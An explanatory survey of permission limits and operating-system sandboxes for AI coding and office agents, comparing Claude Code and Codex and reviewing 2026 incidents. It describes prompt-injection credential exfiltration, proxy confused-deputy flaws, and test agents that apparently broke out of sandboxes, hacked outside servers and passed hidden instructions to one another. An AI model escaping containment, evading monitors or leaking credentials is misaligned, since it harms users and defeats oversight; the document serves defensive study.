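A system can avoid asking for permission during a task by setting all the limits at the start. CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), does this for programming agents. Before the agent reads any project files or tool output, CapScope predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task, and any helper agents receive permissions within that limit. As with CaMeL's plan, instructions hidden in a file come too late to change the limit.

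But a ceiling set this early can't allow for what the agent learns later. Under a narrow ceiling, Alice's agent could find her to-do list but not do the tasks on it. A ceiling broad enough for any likely list would include permissions that an attacker could use.

A policy that adapts can also become stricter. When Progent's initial policies stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Allowing updates reduced this to 1.0%, even though Progent accepted every expansion of permissions, and agents completed more tasks. The attack success rate fell further when Progent accepted only updates that narrowed permissions.

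An agent can request permissions one step at a time without ending up with more than the whole task requires. Xu found that in 98.8–99.5% of 23,448 simulated Google workflows, an agent working this way accumulated no more than the minimum permissions for the whole workflow.

Deciding which expansions to accept is difficult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to relax its restrictions when it updates them. The requests to post on Slack and to forward Alice's inbox both come from emails. She told the agent to follow only one of those emails, but Progent's rules record which calls are allowed, not which email led to each request. Information-flow labels like those in FIDES could record that distinction if someone had marked the to-do list as trusted before the agent opened it.

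## Operating-system sandboxes around agents, 2025–2026

Progent can restrict a Slack message to one recipient because the recipient's name appears in the tool call. A coding agent mostly works through a shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, including programs the agent has just written. Checking the command's text isn't enough to determine everything the command will do. Developers of coding agents have therefore gone back to having the operating system restrict the running process, which it can do without interpreting the command.

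### What the sandbox covers

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can edit and run software on the user's computer. Both build their sandboxes from existing tools. On macOS they use Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux they use bubblewrap, which isolates a process with the same kernel namespaces that containers use. Codex also adds a seccomp filter, which is optional in Claude Code.

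The table compares the settings for local use in Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026. Git records successive versions of the code, and its hooks are scripts it runs automatically.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands may write | The project and a temporary directory | The project and temporary directories |
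| Protected files inside the project | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, Git's hooks and configuration | All of Git's own directory, and the .codex and .agents directories |
| Network | No access until someone or something approves a domain | Off unless the user enables it or approves a command |
| On Windows itself | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

The protected files matter because a command that could edit Claude Code's settings could give itself more permissions or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls as mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are.

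Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost any file the user can, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to them. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project but does not call it mandatory.

Claude Code uses the kernel and a proxy to control network access. On Linux, the kernel gives each sandboxed command a network namespace with no outside connection, so the command can reach the network only through the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested hostname against a list.

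The kernel therefore forces traffic through the proxy, but ordinary software enforces the list of allowed hosts. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot see what a command sends and relies on the host name the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a command might exploit this to reach a host not on the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let private data leak.

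Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. The built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks, and the local MCP servers that supply the agent with extra tools, run with all of the user's permissions. To sandbox all of these together, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine.

If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, although a setting makes Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three reported flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by waiting for the user's answer before applying the project's settings.

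### Fixing a bug and installing a package

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a date-handling bug in her program, and the fix requires a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. She has turned on the sandbox, chosen the mode that runs sandboxed commands without prompts, and left the other settings at their defaults.

1. Claude reads and edits the source code with its built-in file tools. The sandbox does not cover these, so Claude Code's permission rules apply and may require her to approve the edit.
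2. Claude runs the program's tests. They start inside the sandbox, where they can write only to the project and the temporary directory, and she sees no prompt.
3. Claude runs npm to install the package. The proxy's list of domains is still empty, so the command waits while Claude Code asks her about the registry. If she says yes, the approval lasts for the session. If npm also needs to write to a directory outside the project, she can add that directory to the policy.
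4. The package contains a script that npm runs during installation. The script inherits npm's restrictions. It can alter her source code and read most of her files, but it cannot change her shell's startup files or connect to a server that she hasn't approved.
5. Claude runs the tests again. The package's code now runs as part of her program, inside the same sandbox.
6. Claude records the change in Git. Claude Code's sandbox allows this. Codex makes the whole of Git's directory read-only, so it would need approval.

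Step 4 shows why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If the script could connect anywhere, it could send out the keys it can read. If it could write anywhere, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network access.

The protection ends when the developer runs the finished program in an ordinary terminal. The package then has all of her permissions, as the photo tool did on a conventional desktop, so she still has to decide whether to trust it.

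Before the agent starts, Codex's cloud version runs a setup phase that installs the packages the user has specified, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and by default the agent works offline. Watson and colleagues similarly let tcpdump open the capture device before entering capability mode. The drawback is similar too, since an agent that discovers midway that it needs another package cannot download it unless the user has enabled internet access. Because packages are installed while the secrets are still present, this protects the secrets from the agent but not from a malicious installation script.

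Even an offline agent may need information from the web. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the agent with a newly planted instruction, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### Fewer prompts

Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly to reduce approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the company's usage data. Sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

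The post gives no sample size, and the figure measures interruptions, not attacks stopped. The figure also depends on how long each approval lasts. NVIDIA advises that the user approve every action that crosses the boundary, and says that allowing an action once and then running it many times is not an adequate control. In step 3 above, one approval opens the npm registry to every later command in the session. Following NVIDIA's advice would bring back some of the prompts the sandbox removed.

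Because some legitimate programs fail inside the sandbox, Claude Code also lets Claude ask to rerun a failed command without restrictions. Depending on the settings, either the user decides or, in what Anthropic calls auto mode, a second model does. Auto mode can therefore let a model decide when to lift restrictions that the kernel otherwise enforces whatever the agent does. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode as a whole, the second model missed about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. Users and administrators can disable unrestricted retries.

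Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally had no such exception. Anthropic reasoned that its typical user could not judge a shell command, so it ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from the restrictions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not respond, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can use.

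### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what would happen if an attacker tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that defences in the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking the connection or making the credentials unreadable would have prevented this regardless of who wrote the prompt.

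Claude Code offers two ways to protect a credential from sandboxed commands. *Denying* a credential blocks access to the file that holds it, or removes it from the settings that a command inherits, so a command that needs it will fail. *Masking* gives the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when the command sends a request to an approved host. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic labels experimental. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so both methods cover only those that the user or an administrator has listed.

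The web version of Claude Code uses a proxy for Git. Inside the sandbox, Git holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy. When Claude tries to upload a change, the proxy checks details such as whether the change is going to the branch the user configured. It then adds the real credential and passes the request to GitHub. OpenSSH's monitor protects the server's private key in the same way.

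### Isolation and authority

An agent that cannot read a credential may still misuse it through the proxy. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines. PCQuest reports that a flaw in it, patched on 30 November 2026, could let an altered third-party agent kit make the proxy send a developer's keys to a destination the developer had never approved. No program had to leave its virtual machine. The proxy was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. PCQuest adds that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

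Claude Cowork had a related problem, although the attacker did not need any of the user's credentials. Cowork must contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its list of allowed destinations. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. "The sandbox worked perfectly," Anthropic wrote, "and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy had checked the destination address but not which account would receive the files. Anthropic added a check that rejects any request without the session's own token.

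Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to reach an address also lets it use every function available there. OAuth scopes have the same weakness. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a gym's agent whose permissions specified which part of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI therefore separates the sandbox, which determines what an agent can reach, from a second set of rules, which must determine what it may do there, on whose behalf and under what conditions.

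### The 2026 test incidents

Companies test agents' hacking skills inside sandboxes, partly to learn how dangerous a model would be outside one. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had gained internet access during such tests and hacked other organisations' servers.

At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to reach the network only through a proxy that supplied software packages. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy. He writes that agents meant to work separately also used it to communicate with each other, and that the agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

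Other failures were more ordinary. An OpenAI team noticed an agent's messages in late May but did nothing, and the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. OpenAI then rebuilt the machine but left a known flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched. In September, after an agent again made contact with the outside, OpenAI announced it was pausing further training runs of its latest internal model.

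Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured. A misconfigured test can give an agent unintended access even if the sandbox software works correctly, so these incidents provide less evidence than OpenAI's about whether agents can defeat a working sandbox.

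James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, praised both companies for publishing their accounts and thought the explanations plausible. But he told the Harvard Gazette that outsiders could not fully verify them. He could see why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, though he argued that the more people examine a system, the more problems they find. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same argument for open design. Anthropic has published the source code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect that part.

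### Whether better sandboxes are enough

One response to the incidents is that the sandboxes were badly built and that engineers already know how to build better ones. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that the Hugging Face attack would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Its author is chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, and may have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

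He favours a scoring system, published in March 2026 and still under review, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, the network, credentials and the record of what the agent did. It rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the agent's program can ignore it, 2 if separate software enforces it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it while the program runs. By these definitions, Claude Code on Linux would score 3 for denying commands a direct network connection but 2 for its proxy's list of hosts.

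A scale like this would help a buyer distinguish an enforced boundary from an instruction the agent can ignore. It would not reveal a bug in the kernel or the proxy, so a sandbox that relied on an unpatched kernel, as OpenAI's did, could still score 3.

Anthropic's experience also supports the argument. Anthropic says that standard components such as gVisor, seccomp and virtual machines proved dependable across its products, and that the failures came from the software its own engineers had built around them. A new proxy has not been through the years of attacks and repairs that standard components have.

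The opposing view is that agents are becoming good enough at hacking to defeat standard components too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The company concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills because "there is simply too much attack surface", meaning too much code that the agent can try to exploit. Even giving the virtual machine a display adds to the attack surface.

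These two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different conditions. Anthropic's article described products in everyday use and appeared three months before Trail of Bits reported its test. That test involved a model with unusual hacking skills and a virtual machine that had not been stripped down. A smaller one, such as Firecracker with its few simulated devices, would give the agent less to attack. Anderson had asked for a small reference monitor for much the same reason.

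The disagreement is about speed, because patching works if engineers find and fix flaws faster than agents find them. At OpenAI, an up-to-date kernel would have removed one flaw, but the flaws in the proxy were unknown and had no patch. Anthropic itself did not rely on containment alone for every model. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could do too much damage, but it expected models of similar power to become suitable for release as defenders strengthened important systems.

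Supplying patches faster would not settle the other objection, that useful agents need openings in their sandboxes. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, about an open-source personal agent, argues that no sandbox can remove the trade-off between access and security. An agent that manages a user's email has all three parts of the lethal trifecta even if its sandbox has no flaws.

Shared services also connect agents whose sandboxes are separate. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. In Lampson's terms, the store was a storage channel. Green warns that email, Slack and shared documents could connect personal agents in the same way, which would allow the kind of worm that Greshake and colleagues warned of in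 2023.

Test agents are fairly simple to isolate. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data, and each test could have its own package store. Personal agents cannot avoid sharing a channel if their job is to exchange messages with other people, whose own agents may read and answer those messages.
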